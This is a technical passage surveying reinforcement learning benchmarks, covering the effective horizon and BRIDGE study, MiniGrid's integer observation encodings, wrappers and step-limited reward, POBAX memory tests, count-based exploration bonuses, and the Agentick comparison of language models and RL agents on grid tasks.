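The effective horizon is the main alternative to the diameter and the gaps for predicting how well deep agents will do. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) starts from a property that many benchmark tasks share. In about two thirds of the environments examined, an agent can act optimally by always choosing the action that would have the highest value if every later action were completely random. The endless version of the four by four board also has this property.

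When this fails, looking a few steps ahead often works. From the current state, their algorithm GORP (greedy over random policy) tries every sequence of k actions, follows each one with random moves until the episode ends, and repeats this m times per sequence. It then keeps the first action of the sequence with the best average return, moves on one step and starts again.

With A actions and episodes of T steps, this takes T² × Aᵏ × m steps. The same number can be written as T² × Aᴴ, where

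H = k + log_A(m).

The effective horizon is the smallest H, over all choices of k, that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding the best policy. It grows when the agent has to search further ahead, or when good and bad actions differ so little that it takes many random games to tell them apart.

DeepSea, the exploration task from bsuite, shows how large the effective horizon can get. Moving right on the first step loses 0.01/N but keeps a 2^−(N−1) chance that random play will reach the reward of 1. The expected penalties on later steps are the same whichever way the agent goes first, so random play favours right only if 2^−(N−1) is greater than 0.01/N, which is true up to N = 11. At N = 50, the agent has to look 44 steps ahead before the best sequence begins with a move to the right. GORP would therefore have to compare about 18 trillion sequences, and the effective horizon is at least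 44 out of a possible 50.

However, Bootstrapped DQN solves large DeepSea grids because it doesn't explore at random. The effective horizon predicts the performance of agents that explore randomly, such as PPO and ordinary DQN.

Long delays do not necessarily make the effective horizon longer. Suppose every correct action earns 1, but the agent receives the whole sum only at the end of the episode. An agent that only counts the next few rewards learns nothing from them. GORP plays every episode to the end, so it gets the same totals as it would without the delay.

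### BRIDGE

To test the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 deterministic environments: 67 from Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen collection of generated games and 33 MiniGrid tasks. They computed exact values by listing every state of each environment, up to tens of millions. They shortened the games to keep the lists manageable. Most of the Atari versions allow two actions per second and last from 10 to 200 actions, so some last only five seconds.

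They then trained PPO and DQN for up to five million steps on each environment. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of the 104 environments where acting greedily on the random agent's values is optimal, and in only 15 of the other 51.

For the environments that an agent did solve, they compared the number of steps it needed with the number that several theoretical bounds predicted. The table gives the rank correlations:

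| Basis of the prediction | PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Steps of lookahead needed if later rewards are ignored | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Time for random play to try every action in every state | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| States × actions × episode length | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Steps the other deep agent needed | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The effective horizon ranks environments for PPO about as well as DQN's results do. Its absolute predictions are less accurate, typically off by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN. Its advantage over simpler bounds also shrinks in predicting whether DQN will succeed at all, where it is right for 86% of environments and two of those bounds are right for 85%.

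A further test used 77 versions of the MiniGrid tasks with extra rewards for useful steps, such as opening doors. The effective horizon's predictions of how much these rewards would speed up learning correlated with the actual change at 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For DQN, the measure that ignores later rewards predicted the change better, with a correlation of 0.70.

Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the main gap in the effective horizon is that it treats every step of the episode as a separate problem and leaves out generalisation. In a 30-step version of Pong it predicts that learning will take about five billion steps, but PPO and DQN both needed fewer than 500,000. Their explanation is that a network that has learned to hit the ball once can do it again in the next rally.

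### Extensions and replies

GORP memorises a fixed sequence of actions, which is useless when the same sequence can lead to different states. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) therefore replaced its averages with a neural network that estimates the random agent's values from whatever states come up. They call the algorithm SQIRL and tested it on the BRIDGE environments with sticky actions, where the previous action has a 25% chance of being repeated.

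Acting greedily on the random agent's values could still solve more than half of these environments almost perfectly. PPO solved 96 of the 155, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. In the deterministic versions PPO had solved 95 and DQN 117, so sticky actions seem to have hurt DQN far more. PPO or DQN also solved every environment that SQIRL solved. The number of steps SQIRL needed correlated more strongly with PPO's (0.83) and DQN's (0.56) than those two did with each other (0.48). This is good evidence that deep agents often succeed because the random agent's values already favor good actions. SQIRL needed separate tuning for each environment, and its designers present it as a tool for explaining deep agents, not as a replacement for them.

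*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves the same property for language models solving maths problems, where each token leads to a new state and the only reward is for a correct final answer. A random agent's value for an action is the agent's chance of reaching a correct answer after taking it, so the value is above zero exactly when a correct answer is still within reach. Choosing the highest value at every step therefore always leads to a correct answer. The values can still be hard to estimate, since in a long problem they can be as tiny as those in DeepSea.

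*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) suggests why the property should matter. It studies policies that imitate what a random agent does in the games where it succeeds. Such a policy can be incoherent, meaning its actions are not the best ones given how it will behave later. If deep agents learn roughly this kind of policy, they should struggle where it is most incoherent. In 140 small random MDPs, incoherence had a correlation of 0.244 with an estimate of the effective horizon. This is weak support, since incoherence accounts for about 6% of the variation and the experiment included no deep agents.

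*The Effective Horizon Challenge*, a workshop paper by Laidlaw, Khalil and colleagues, concludes that many popular benchmarks may be easier than their designers intended because their effective horizons are short. It introduces a benchmark with much longer effective horizons.

### Why BRIDGE and Pharos disagree

The effective horizon did well in BRIDGE, but it was one of the three measures in the Pharos regression with an R² of 0.09. The two studies measured different things. The BRIDGE correlations leave out all environments the agent failed to solve, while the Pharos regressions predict regret, which failed runs also have. A rank correlation also depends only on order, which is easier to get right when the environments differ as widely as they do in BRIDGE.

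The most important difference is that BRIDGE used only one encoding for each environment. The MiniGrid tasks went to a fully connected network and the Atari and Procgen games to a convolutional one, so the results can't show how the agents would have performed with the other form of input. If Conserva and colleagues had trained their agents only on vectors, they would have reported an R² of about 0.6 and might have drawn a much more favourable conclusion. In 2022 Conserva and Rauber had reported a clear relation between two tabular measures and the performance of four deep agents in Colosseum.

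Like the diameter, the effective horizon depends only on the MDP, so it is always the same for the image and vector versions of a Pharos task. DQN scored 0.00 on one version of the 4×4 lake and 0.98 on the other, and no formula that uses only the MDP could have predicted both results.

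## MiniGrid: a partial view coded as integers

Colosseum and Pharos let the experimenter choose how the agent observes a state, but researchers who use a ready-made grid world often keep its default observation. MiniGrid, which supplied 33 of the 155 environments in BRIDGE, gives the agent a small array of integer codes for the cells in front of it. Even its simplest tasks therefore combine an awkward encoding with a partial view.

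*Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes the library and its three-dimensional counterpart. MiniGrid began at Mila, an AI institute in Québec, as a tool for graduate students, so the developers prioritized making it simple and easy to change. It needs few other packages, and a new room takes four commands, which make the grid, wall it in, place the goal and place the agent. Version 3.0.0 had 81 environments of its own, according to EnvPool's *Minigrid* page, plus 96 from BabyAI, where the agent follows instructions in simple English.

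The agent faces one of four directions and usually has seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens doors) and done. In an empty room the last four do nothing, so an agent that acts at random wastes four sevenths of its steps. Moves always succeed by default. Many tasks generate a new layout for each episode.

### Tasks for particular difficulties

DoorKey, on which Colosseum's MG-DoorKey is based, comes on boards with sides from 5 to 16. The Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page attributes its difficulty to the sparse reward, since the agent earns nothing until it has fetched the key, unlocked the door and reached a green goal square. The *MiniGrid* page of DI-engine, a reinforcement learning library, reports results for R2D2, a version of DQN with a recurrent network. R2D2 reaches an average reward above 0.95 within half a million steps in an 8×8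 empty room, but takes up to 20 million steps to exceed 0.2 on the 16×16 DoorKey board.

MultiRoom connects two, four or six rooms in sequence, with a closed door between each room and the next. The Farama Foundation's *Multi Room* page calls it extremely difficult to solve with reinforcement learning alone and recommends adding rooms gradually as the agent improves.

Crossing comes in two versions. In one, rivers of lava run across the room, each with a single safe gap, and stepping into the lava ends the episode. In the other, walls replace the lava, which makes the task much easier according to the Farama Foundation's *Crossing* page. Walls also block the agent's view, while lava does not, so comparing the two versions does not isolate the effect of fatal mistakes.

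In the Farama Foundation's *Memory* task, the agent sees an object in a small room, walks down a corridor and has to choose the matching object from two at the far end. The episode ends when it reaches either one. An agent without memory can only guess, so it succeeds half the time even if it navigates perfectly.

Two other tasks change the environment itself. In Dynamic Obstacles, balls move around the room, and a collision ends the episode with a reward of −1. Only the three movement actions are available, according to the Farama Foundation's *Dynamic Obstacles* page. Dist Shift has two slightly different arrangements of lava, so an agent can train on one and be tested on the other. It adapts one of the safety gridworlds of Leike and colleagues, and the Farama Foundation's *Dist Shift* page describes it as a test of generalisation.

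### Reading an observation cell by cell

The default observation consists of an array called "image", a number for the direction the agent faces, and a "mission", a sentence such as "get to the green goal square". The image has 7 × 7 cells with three integers in each, 147 numbers in all. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues describe it as a top-down render of the agent's view, but it contains no pixels.

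The three integers stand for the object, its colour and its state. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.core.constants* defines eleven object codes. Code 0 marks a cell the agent can't see, 1 an empty cell, 2 a wall and 3 plain floor. Doors have the code 4, keys 5, balls 6 and boxes 7, and the last three codes stand for the goal (8), lava (9) and the agent itself (10). The colours are red 0, green 1, blue 2, purple 3, yellow 4 and grey 5. The state matters mainly for doors, which can be open (0), closed (1) or locked (2). A locked yellow door is (4, 4, 2), and a grey wall is (2, 5, 0).

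The smallest empty room is five by five including its outer wall, so the agent can walk on nine cells. It starts in the top-left one, facing right, and the goal is in the bottom-right one. MiniGrid rotates the view so that the agent is always in the middle of the bottom row, looking up:

| | 3 left | 2 left | 1 left | Straight ahead | 1 right | 2 right | 3 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
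| 3 to 6 cells ahead | 2 5 0 | 2 5 0 | 2 5 0 | 2 5 0 | 2 5 0 | 2 5 0 | 2 5 0 |
| 2 cells ahead | 2 5 0 | 2 5 0 | 2 5 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 8 1 0 | 2 5 0 |
| 1 cell ahead | 2 5 0 | 2 5 0 | 2 5 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 2 5 0 |
| Agent's row | 2 5 0 | 2 5 0 | 2 5 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 2 5 0 |

The goal, a green square two cells ahead of the agent and two to the right, is coded as (8, 1, 0). Forty of the 49 cells are coded as wall, but only eleven are actual walls and the other 29 are outside the map. The agent's own cell, in the middle of the bottom row, is coded as empty. If the agent were carrying a key, the key would appear there, so the agent doesn't have to remember picking it up.

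### Labels that look like quantities

The codes have the same false ordering as Colosseum's image matrix. A key is 5, between a door at 4 and a ball at 6. A single unit can respond to everything above 5 or everything below it, but not to 5 alone. With rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, a network needs three of them to detect a key:

max(0, x − 4) − 2 × max(0, x − 5) + max(0, x − 6).

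This expression equals 1 when x is 5 and 0 for every other object. With one-hot codes, one weight is enough to detect that object. A network can learn the longer expression, but it has to learn it from rewards, which are rare in MiniGrid.

Some evidence suggests that this slows learning in practice. *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui et al., 2020) replaced the raw integers with learned vectors, one for each code, and made two other small changes to the network. Together, the three changes made reinforcement learning up to three times as sample-efficient, but the effect of replacing the integers can't be separated from that figure.

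The array also fits badly with standard software. The usual convolutional network for Atari games starts with filters of 8 × 8 pixels, larger than the whole view, and Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues wrote a smaller network for their experiments. Because MiniGrid declares the array as an image with values up to 255, a training library may divide everything by 255, which leaves all the object codes between 0 and 0.04.

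### The wrappers

An experimenter can change the observation with a wrapper, a layer of code around the environment that alters what goes in or comes out. The sizes below follow from the Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.wrappers*:

| Wrapper | What the agent receives | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Three codes for each cell in view | 147 |
| View size 5 | The same for a 5×5 view | 75 |
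| One-hot | Twenty 0s and 1s for each cell in view | 980 |
| RGB, partial | A picture of the view, 8×8 pixels for each cell | 9,408 |
| Full view, 16×16 board | Three codes for each cell of the board | 768 |
| RGB, full, 16×16 board | A picture of the whole board | 49,152 |
| Flat | The 147 codes followed by the mission, letter by letter | 2,835 |

All but the flat wrapper leave the direction and the mission alongside the array.

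The one-hot wrapper uses eleven places for the object, six for the colour and three for the state, so a grey wall has a 1 in three places and 0 in the other seventeen. The wrapper doesn't work on top of the full view, because the agent's cell there has a heading from 0 to 3 in the state position and the wrapper has no place for a 3. An experimenter who wants to vary the encoding and the extent of the view separately has to fix that first.

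The full view also omits the key that the agent is carrying, which the partial view includes. The full view marks the agent's cell with the code for an agent, so the carried key doesn't appear anywhere on the board. In DoorKey this does no harm, because if the key is missing, the agent must have it. By default, the full picture highlights the cells that the agent would see in its partial view, and a network has to learn to recognize what is in those cells despite the highlighting.

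A MiniGrid wrapper makes moves unreliable by keeping the agent's action with probability 0.9 and otherwise executing one of the first six actions at random. This works like a p_rand of 0.1, but the effect depends on the action set. In an empty room, three of the six actions do nothing, whereas in Colosseum's MG-Empty every random action is a turn or a move. The environment's seed doesn't control the wrapper's random number generator, so two runs with the same seed can still get different random actions.

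### 147 numbers of grid and 2,592 of text

The flat wrapper joins the grid and the mission text into one vector for a fully connected network. In the older package, gym-minigrid, that vector had 2,739 numbers, and DI-engine uses this size. The grid takes 147 of them, and the other 2,592 encode the mission as 96 character positions with 27 possible characters each (26 letters and the space). The current code also allows a comma, which increases the mission text to 28 × 96 = 2,688 numbers and the total to 2,835, so a network built for the old input size can't process the new vector.

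In DoorKey the mission is always "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal". It has 53 characters, so the same 53 text entries are 1 at every step of every episode and the rest are always 0, and the agent learns nothing from them. In DI-engine's network, whose first layer has 128 units, about 332,000 of the 351,000 first-layer weights connect to the text. The text is useful only where the mission varies, as in tasks that ask for a particular object in a particular colour. The wrapper also discards the agent's direction, which does vary in DoorKey.

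### Does a policy survive a change of encoding?

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues tested whether what an agent learns from the integer codes carries over to pictures. They built the same task in MiniGrid and in Miniworld, where the agent sees a first-person image of a three-dimensional room. An instruction such as "go to the red ball" names one of six colours and one of three objects. They trained PPO on the MiniGrid version, then copied parts of its network into a new agent, which they trained on the Miniworld version for 200,000 steps. They compared the area under this agent's reward curve with that of an agent that started from random weights.

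The network has a part that reads the instruction, a part that reads the image, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates values. The experiment copied combinations of the instruction reader, the actor and the critic, and then either let the copied weights change during training or froze them:

| Copied parts | Change in area, weights free | Change in area, weights frozen |
|---|---|---|
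| Critic | +4.0% | +2.8% |
| Critic and instruction reader | +3.2% | 0.0% |
| Instruction reader | +0.1% | −3.8% |
| Actor | −8.9% | −4.7% |
| Actor and instruction reader | −20.7% | −13.2% |
| All three | −9.5% | −31.0% |

The best gain was 4.0% with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, so the benefit was small at most. Copying the actor always hurt, possibly because it had learned to respond to the internal features of the old image reader, which the new one doesn't produce. So the policy was tied to its encoding, even though the two tasks have the same goal and instructions.

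Ten people also tried the four-rooms task with a partial view. Five played ten episodes in MiniGrid and then ten in Miniworld, where their average reward was 0.87. The other five went straight to Miniworld and averaged 0.90. The groups are far too small to rule out a benefit from practicing in MiniGrid, but the result doesn't suggest a large one.

### The reward depends on the step limit

Reaching the goal in MiniGrid earns

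1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit),

and failure earns 0. Success on the last permitted step is therefore worth 0.1. An agent that reaches the goal in 50 steps scores 0.55 if the limit is 100, 0.82 if it is 250 and 0.955 if it is 1,000. Its behaviour is the same each time.

The limit can also reverse a ranking. Suppose agent A always reaches the goal but needs 90 steps, while agent B gets there in 20 steps in half of the episodes and never in the other half:

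| Step limit | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| 250 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.49 |

R2D2's average of 0.2 on the large DoorKey board could mean that it succeeded in about a fifth of episodes, or that it succeeded in every episode after using 89% of the permitted steps. Reporting the success rate and the number of steps separately would distinguish these cases.

The formula also makes the reward depend on the step count, so the same action in the same cell earns less later in the episode. The observation doesn't include the step count.

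Users could easily miss all of this. According to the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes*, the documentation gave the reward for success as 1 until version 2.2.0, in March 2023. That release also fixed the 6×6 version of DoorKey, which had actually been 5×5, so older results reported for the 6×6 board are for the smaller one. Since late 2022, users have been able to set the step limit in every environment, so papers have to report it too.

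### Equal names, different tasks

Other libraries have copied MiniGrid's tasks and changed them on the way. Colosseum's MG-Empty, MG-Rooms and MG-DoorKey are re-creations in which the agent can observe the full state. Beyond that, the two empty rooms differ in nearly everything except their layout:

| | MiniGrid's Empty | Colosseum's MG-Empty |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Seven, four of them useless here | Three |
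| Observation | A 7×7 view by default | The whole state, in any of the six encodings |
| Reward | Once, at the goal, and less for a slow agent | 1 for each step at the goal by default |
| End | At the goal or the step limit | At a fixed horizon, or never |

An agent in MG-Empty has to find the goal and stay there, while an agent in the original only has to find it once, so regret in one environment is weak evidence about the score in the other.

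MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.minigrid_env* keeps the original rooms but sets its own step limit and turns every positive reward into 1. Taking longer to reach the goal then lowers an agent's return only through the discount factor. MiniHack, a set of tasks built on the game NetHack, has its own versions of MultiRoom and Crossing, also with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The name DoorKey or MultiRoom in a table of results therefore identifies a family of tasks, and a reader needs the library, its version, the wrappers and the step limit to identify the exact task.

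### The view as a difficulty parameter

MiniGrid's view-size wrapper accepts any odd size from 3 upwards, which makes it possible to hide more or less of the same board. In an empty room with a side of 16, the agent can stand on 14 × 14 = 196 cells with four headings, so there are 784 situations. If one leaves the goal square aside, what the agent sees depends only on how far away the walls are:

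| View | Different views | Share of situations with no wall in sight |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 9 | 73% |
| 5×5 | 25 | 51% |
| 7×7 | 49 | 33% |
| Whole board | 784 | 0% |

Even with the default view, a third of the situations look identical, but the restriction may not make the task harder. In the standard version, the agent starts in the top-left corner facing right, and the goal is in the bottom-right corner. An agent that moves forward whenever the cell ahead is free, and otherwise turns right, takes the shortest route. It needs no memory and needs to see only the cell ahead. So a task can be formally partially observable even when the missing information would not help the agent.

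Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, call an environment memory-improvable if agents with more state information do better than agents with less, all other factors being roughly equal. To test for this, an experimenter trains the same algorithm on the restricted observation and on a richer one. The restricted agent's score is the floor, and the better-informed agent's score is the ceiling. If there is a gap between them, an agent with memory has room to improve, and any improvement above the floor probably comes from memory. If there is no gap, a memory agent that scores better must be doing so for some other reason.

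Tao and colleagues used this test to find a problem in a popular memory benchmark, in which simulated robots receive only part of their own state. On most of these tasks, recurrent agents with partial observations beat memoryless agents that received the full state, so the recurrent network evidently helped for reasons other than remembering.

### POBAX and its mazes

Tao and colleagues built the POBAX benchmark from environments that pass the test. It includes two MiniGrid-style mazes with layouts from the DeepMind Lab navigation levels. The start and goal positions change each episode. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward. It earns a reward of 1 at the goal, and the discount factor is 0.99, so a goal 100 steps away is worth 0.37 and one 500 steps away is worth less than 0.01.

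The agent sees only the block of six cells in front of it, three wide and two deep. For each cell, it learns whether there is a wall and whether the goal is there. With at most one goal, there are at most 256 different observations for all the positions and headings in a maze. The agent in the ceiling condition has no memory and doesn't need any, because it receives its heading and the whole map, shifted so that the agent is always in the centre.

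Tao and colleagues tested three PPO agents with memory. Two used a recurrent network, one of them with an extra training signal designed for partial observability, and the third used a transformer, which looks back over a window of past steps. They trained the agents for 10 million steps on the first maze and 100 million on the second. They chose each agent's learning settings with five seeds and ran the final comparison with 30. Across the whole of POBAX, all three agents ended between the floor and the ceiling, so memory helped but did not make up for all of the missing information.

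Even an agent with perfect memory cannot reach the ceiling, however, just as the agent that could sense only walls could not reach 8.65 on the four by four board. Here the agent does not know where the goal is and has to search for it. Suppose the goal is at one end of a corridor, ten steps to the agent's left or right. Ignoring turns, an agent with the map earns 0.99¹⁰ = 0.90. An agent without it goes the wrong way half the time and then needs 30 steps, so it averages 0.82, and memory cannot close the gap of 0.08.

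Tao and colleagues make the same distinction with the game Battleship. An agent could see only whether its last shot hit, a record of all its shots, or the ships themselves. An ideal memory would let the first agent match the second, but usually not the third. For their Battleship task, they used the average score of an optimal player as the ceiling. The mazes have no such reference, so the gap in the mazes overstates how much the memory agents still have to learn.

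It is also hard to keep "all other factors roughly equal." In the first maze, running 256 copies of the environment at once worked better than running 64, although the total number of steps was the same. In RockSample, where a rover searches a grid for good rocks, Tao and colleagues gave the ceiling agent a recurrent network too, because it learned better with one even though its observation already included everything worth remembering. They left out a third, larger maze, where all three memory agents failed. They attributed the failures to exploration and sparse rewards as well as to the difficulty of finding one's way. Like the large DoorKey boards, that maze combines several difficulties, so a low score on it would be little evidence about an agent's memory.

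They also left out two kinds of task that other testbeds use. They doubt that adding noise to the state gives a clear signal, because agents without memory already did well in the noisy versions of two classic control tasks. They consider tests of pure recall, such as repeating a shuffled deck of cards backwards, useful for little beyond diagnosing memory length.

### Recognising the situation and choosing the action

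An agent with a partial view can fail because it misjudges its situation, or because it judges the situation correctly but acts badly. Regret measures the combined loss from both.

In the Memory task, an agent might recall the starting object correctly in 90% of episodes and, at the end of the corridor, go to the object that matches its recollection 90% of the time. It succeeds when it does both or neither, which happens in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of episodes. An agent with perfect recall that goes the wrong way 18% of the time would have the same score.

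To separate recognition errors from decision errors, the experimenter can give the agent's policy the true object in place of its recollection and change nothing else. Success rises from 82% to 90%, so recognition accounts for 8 of the 18 points lost and decisions for the other 10. If the experimenter corrects the decisions first and leaves the recollection alone, success also rises to 90%, but now decisions account for 8 points and recognition for 10. The split depends on the order because the two mistakes cancel in some episodes, so a study that reports such a split should state which part it corrected first.

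Telling recognition errors from errors in choosing an action is simple if the agent has a separate component that identifies the state, as in the decoding algorithm of Du and colleagues. In a recurrent network, the same hidden state stores what the agent remembers and determines its choice. The usual substitute is to train a small extra network to identify the object from the agent's memory. If this network can't, recognition is at fault. Otherwise the memory contains the information, but the agent may not be using it.

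The ceiling agent in POBAX has the better observation from the start of training, so it can also explore better and develop a different policy. Its advantage over the floor agent measures how much the information helps during learning, whereas the substitution in the Memory example measures only what the trained agent loses by misremembering.

### Counting what the agent has seen

The encoding also affects exploration. In tasks with sparse rewards, researchers often add a novelty bonus, usually 1/√n for the nth visit to the same place. Visits are easy to count in a grid world, but researchers have to define "the same place" first.

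MiniGrid has two wrappers that add exploration bonuses based on counts. One counts visits to each position, and the other counts combinations of position, heading and action. Both use the agent's true position, which the agent itself may not be able to observe, so comparing them with a method that uses only the agent's observations isn't fair.

A bonus based only on position also ignores other changes in the agent's situation. In DoorKey, an agent that has just picked up the key gets almost nothing for returning to the door, because it has already visited those cells. The bonuses are also large compared with the task reward. An agent that stands still in a new cell for 100 steps collects about 18.6, while reaching the goal gives at most 1 and ends the episode, along with any further bonuses. Version 3.1.0, released in May 2026, was announced with an option to scale the position bonus down,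 but the published code accepts the user's value and then sets the scale to 1. Each copy of the environment also keeps its own counts, so 256 parallel copies can give the first-visit bonus for the same cell 256 times.

Counting observations instead makes the result depend on the encoding. In the 16×16 empty room, the default array gives 49 distinct observations, adding the direction gives 196, and the full view gives 784. With the array alone, an agent that spreads 10,000 steps evenly over the room sees the view without walls about 3,300 times, and the bonus for it falls to 0.017. The agent then gets almost no bonus for entering a part of the middle that it has never visited, because it looks the same as the parts already visited.

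The full view has the opposite problem when the layout changes between episodes. Any new arrangement of walls makes every observation new, so the bonus starts again at 1, and a count over all of training in effect becomes a count within one episode.

*A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) found that episodic bonuses, which start afresh in each episode, did best when episodes had little in common, while global bonuses, computed over the whole of training, did well when episodes shared more structure. Combining the two was more robust. In MiniGrid, how much two episodes share depends partly on the encoding, because two DoorKey boards can have many 7×7 views in common but no full view. The reseeding wrapper, which repeats a fixed list of layouts, lets an experimenter change the amount of shared structure without changing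 the encoding.

Exact counting fails if an experimenter adds Gaussian noise to each entry, as Colosseum does, because no observation occurs twice. Every step then earns the full bonus of 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer a new room to the one it is in.

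## Agentick and text grids: the same state for learned agents and language models

Language models also play grid worlds, usually on boards they were not trained on. They read text, and many also accept images, so an experimenter has to write out or draw each state and turn the model's reply into a move. Researchers call the code and prompt that do this the harness.

*Agentick* (Berseth, 2026), released in May 2026, puts language models and reinforcement learning agents on the same grids. It has 37 tasks in six categories: navigation, planning, reasoning, memory, generalisation and coordination with other agents. A program generates a new layout for each seed at one of four difficulty levels, from easy to expert. The environment produces five observations of every state at once, so an experimenter can change what the agent receives without changing the moves or the rewards.

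### One state in five forms

Berseth prints all five observations for one state of KeyDoorPuzzle, on an 11×11 board of medium difficulty. The first is a text grid, or ASCII grid:

```
# # # # # # # # # # #
# . . # # # # # # # #
# . . # # # # # # # #
# Kg. # . . . # . . #
# ^ . # . . . # . . #
# . . Dg. . . # . . #
# . . # . Kr. # . . #
# . . # . . . Dr. G #
# # # # # . . # # # #
# # # # # . . # # # #
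# # # # # # # # # # #
```

The agent (^) faces north. It has to pick up the gold key (Kg), open the gold door (Dg), do the same with the red key and door, and walk to the goal (G). The gold door looks like this in each form:

| Form | The gold door | Are the walls there? |
|---|---|---|
| Text grid | `Dg` in the sixth row | Yes |
| Prose | "a closed gold door to your right (3 steps)" | No |
| Dictionary | An entry with type "door", position [3, 5], distance 3 and colour "gold" | No |
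| Arrays | A 3 in the layer for objects and a colour code in another layer | Yes |
| Picture, 512×512 pixels | A drawing of a door, seen at an angle | Mostly, since the perspective can hide cells |

The prose omits the walls and is also vague about positions. The door is two columns to the right of the agent and one row down, but the prose gives only the direction "right" and a total of three steps. The same description would fit a door three columns to the right in the agent's own row. An agent that follows it literally and keeps moving right hits a wall on its second move.

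The prose also gives directions relative to the agent's heading, while the moves are up, down, left and right on the board. An agent facing south has to translate "to your right" into a move left. The sample on the *Observations* page of Agentick's online documentation gives coordinates and a compass direction instead, so the prose apparently has more than one version.

The dictionary gives exact coordinates but no walls. In both forms, the only sign of a wall is that the list of valid actions lacks "move left", because the agent stands against the edge. The arrays contain the whole board in four layers of 121 integers, which are arbitrary codes much like MiniGrid's.

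### The oracle-normalised score

Different tasks pay different rewards, so Berseth places each agent on a scale between random play and a reference policy:

score = (agent's return − random agent's return) / (oracle's return − random agent's return).

Each task has an oracle, a program that can look up the position of every object and compute shortest paths. On the four by four board from the beginning, a random agent averages about 1.73 over ten steps, and the best policy averages 8.65. An agent that averages 5.19 is halfway between them and scores 0.5. An agent that never moves earns 1 and scores −0.11. An agent that alternates left and up without using its observations earns 7.975 and scores 0.90, so a high score doesn't prove that an agent can read its observations.

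An agent can score above 1 in Agentick, because the oracle can fall short of the optimum in tasks with random elements. If the oracle barely beats random play, a small change in return causes a large change in the score.

### Results

Berseth tested every agent on the same 25 layouts for each task and level, 3,700 episodes in all. The table lists the main agents. Qwen3.5-4B is an open model with 4 billion parameters.

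| Agent | Observation | Preparation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | Text grid | 250,000 single steps by the oracle, to imitate | 0.447 |
| GPT-5 mini | Text grid | None, reasons before each move | 0.309 |
| PPO | Small greyscale pictures | 2 million steps of practice for each task and level | 0.287 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Text grid | None, reasons before each move | 0.228 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Prose | None, reasons before each move | 0.181 |
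| Qwen3.5-4B | Text grid | None, answers with a move only | 0.023 |

GPT-5 mini's lead over PPO depends heavily on how the tasks are weighted. The overall score is the average of the six category scores, so each of the three generalisation tasks counts three times as much as each of the nine planning tasks. If every task counted equally, the lead would shrink from 0.022 to about 0.006.

All agents do worse at each higher level:

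| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | 0.647 | 0.467 | 0.369 | 0.303 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.494 | 0.332 | 0.223 | 0.189 |
| PPO | 0.606 | 0.277 | 0.160 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.445 | 0.259 | 0.110 | 0.098 |
| Average | 0.548 | 0.334 | 0.215 | 0.173 |

The paper labels these figures as success rates, but they are almost certainly normalised scores, because each row averages to the agent's normalised score. PPO's row averages 0.287, while its success rate over all tasks was 0.196. PPO's success rate also fell as tasks got harder. In tests during training, it ended at 0.679 on easy tasks, 0.339 on medium, 0.239 on hard and 0.209 on expert ones.

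PPO beats GPT-5 mini at the easy level but loses at the other three. It is hard to tell why from these results, because Agentick's levels change several things at once, whereas a sweep in bsuite separates one difficulty from another. In KeyDoorPuzzle, for example, a higher level means a larger board, more pairs of keys and doors, and more backtracking.

### What the harness contributes

The two harnesses that Berseth compared differ only in the prompt. The direct prompt calls for a single action number, and the reasoning prompt also calls for two to four sentences on what the model observes and which action helps. With text grids, switching from the direct to the reasoning harness raises the score of Qwen3.5-4B from 0.023 to 0.228, and that of the 0.8-billion-parameter version from 0.020 to 0.094. Berseth describes the gains across models as three- to tenfold. These ratios are large partly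 because the direct scores are close to random play.

Before fine-tuning, the model evidently could not choose a good move from the grid without writing out its reasoning first. Fine-tuning on 250,000 pairs of a text grid and the oracle's action, with no written reasoning, removed that limitation. The model then scored 0.447 with the direct harness and 0.444 with the reasoning harness. The reasoning harness had multiplied the score by ten before training but no longer helped, so the size of a harness effect depends on the model and how it has been trained.

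Both harnesses also restrict the models in ways that affect the other results. They pass on only the current observation, so a language model has no access to earlier steps, even in the memory tasks. GPT-5 mini's score of 0.348 in that category presumably comes from the parts that need no memory. The reasoning prompt also keeps the original instruction to reply with only the action number, and then contradicts it.

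The models could write at most 100 tokens (roughly, words or parts of words) per step. GPT-5 mini and the two other commercial models solved none of the hard versions of five reasoning tasks, including LightsOut, a puzzle in which each switch also toggles its neighbours. The experiment doesn't test Berseth's suggestion that prompting alone can't produce systematic search, because 100 tokens leave almost no room for search. Berseth also used cheaper models because of budget limits, and much stronger ones are now available.

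### How fair is the comparison?

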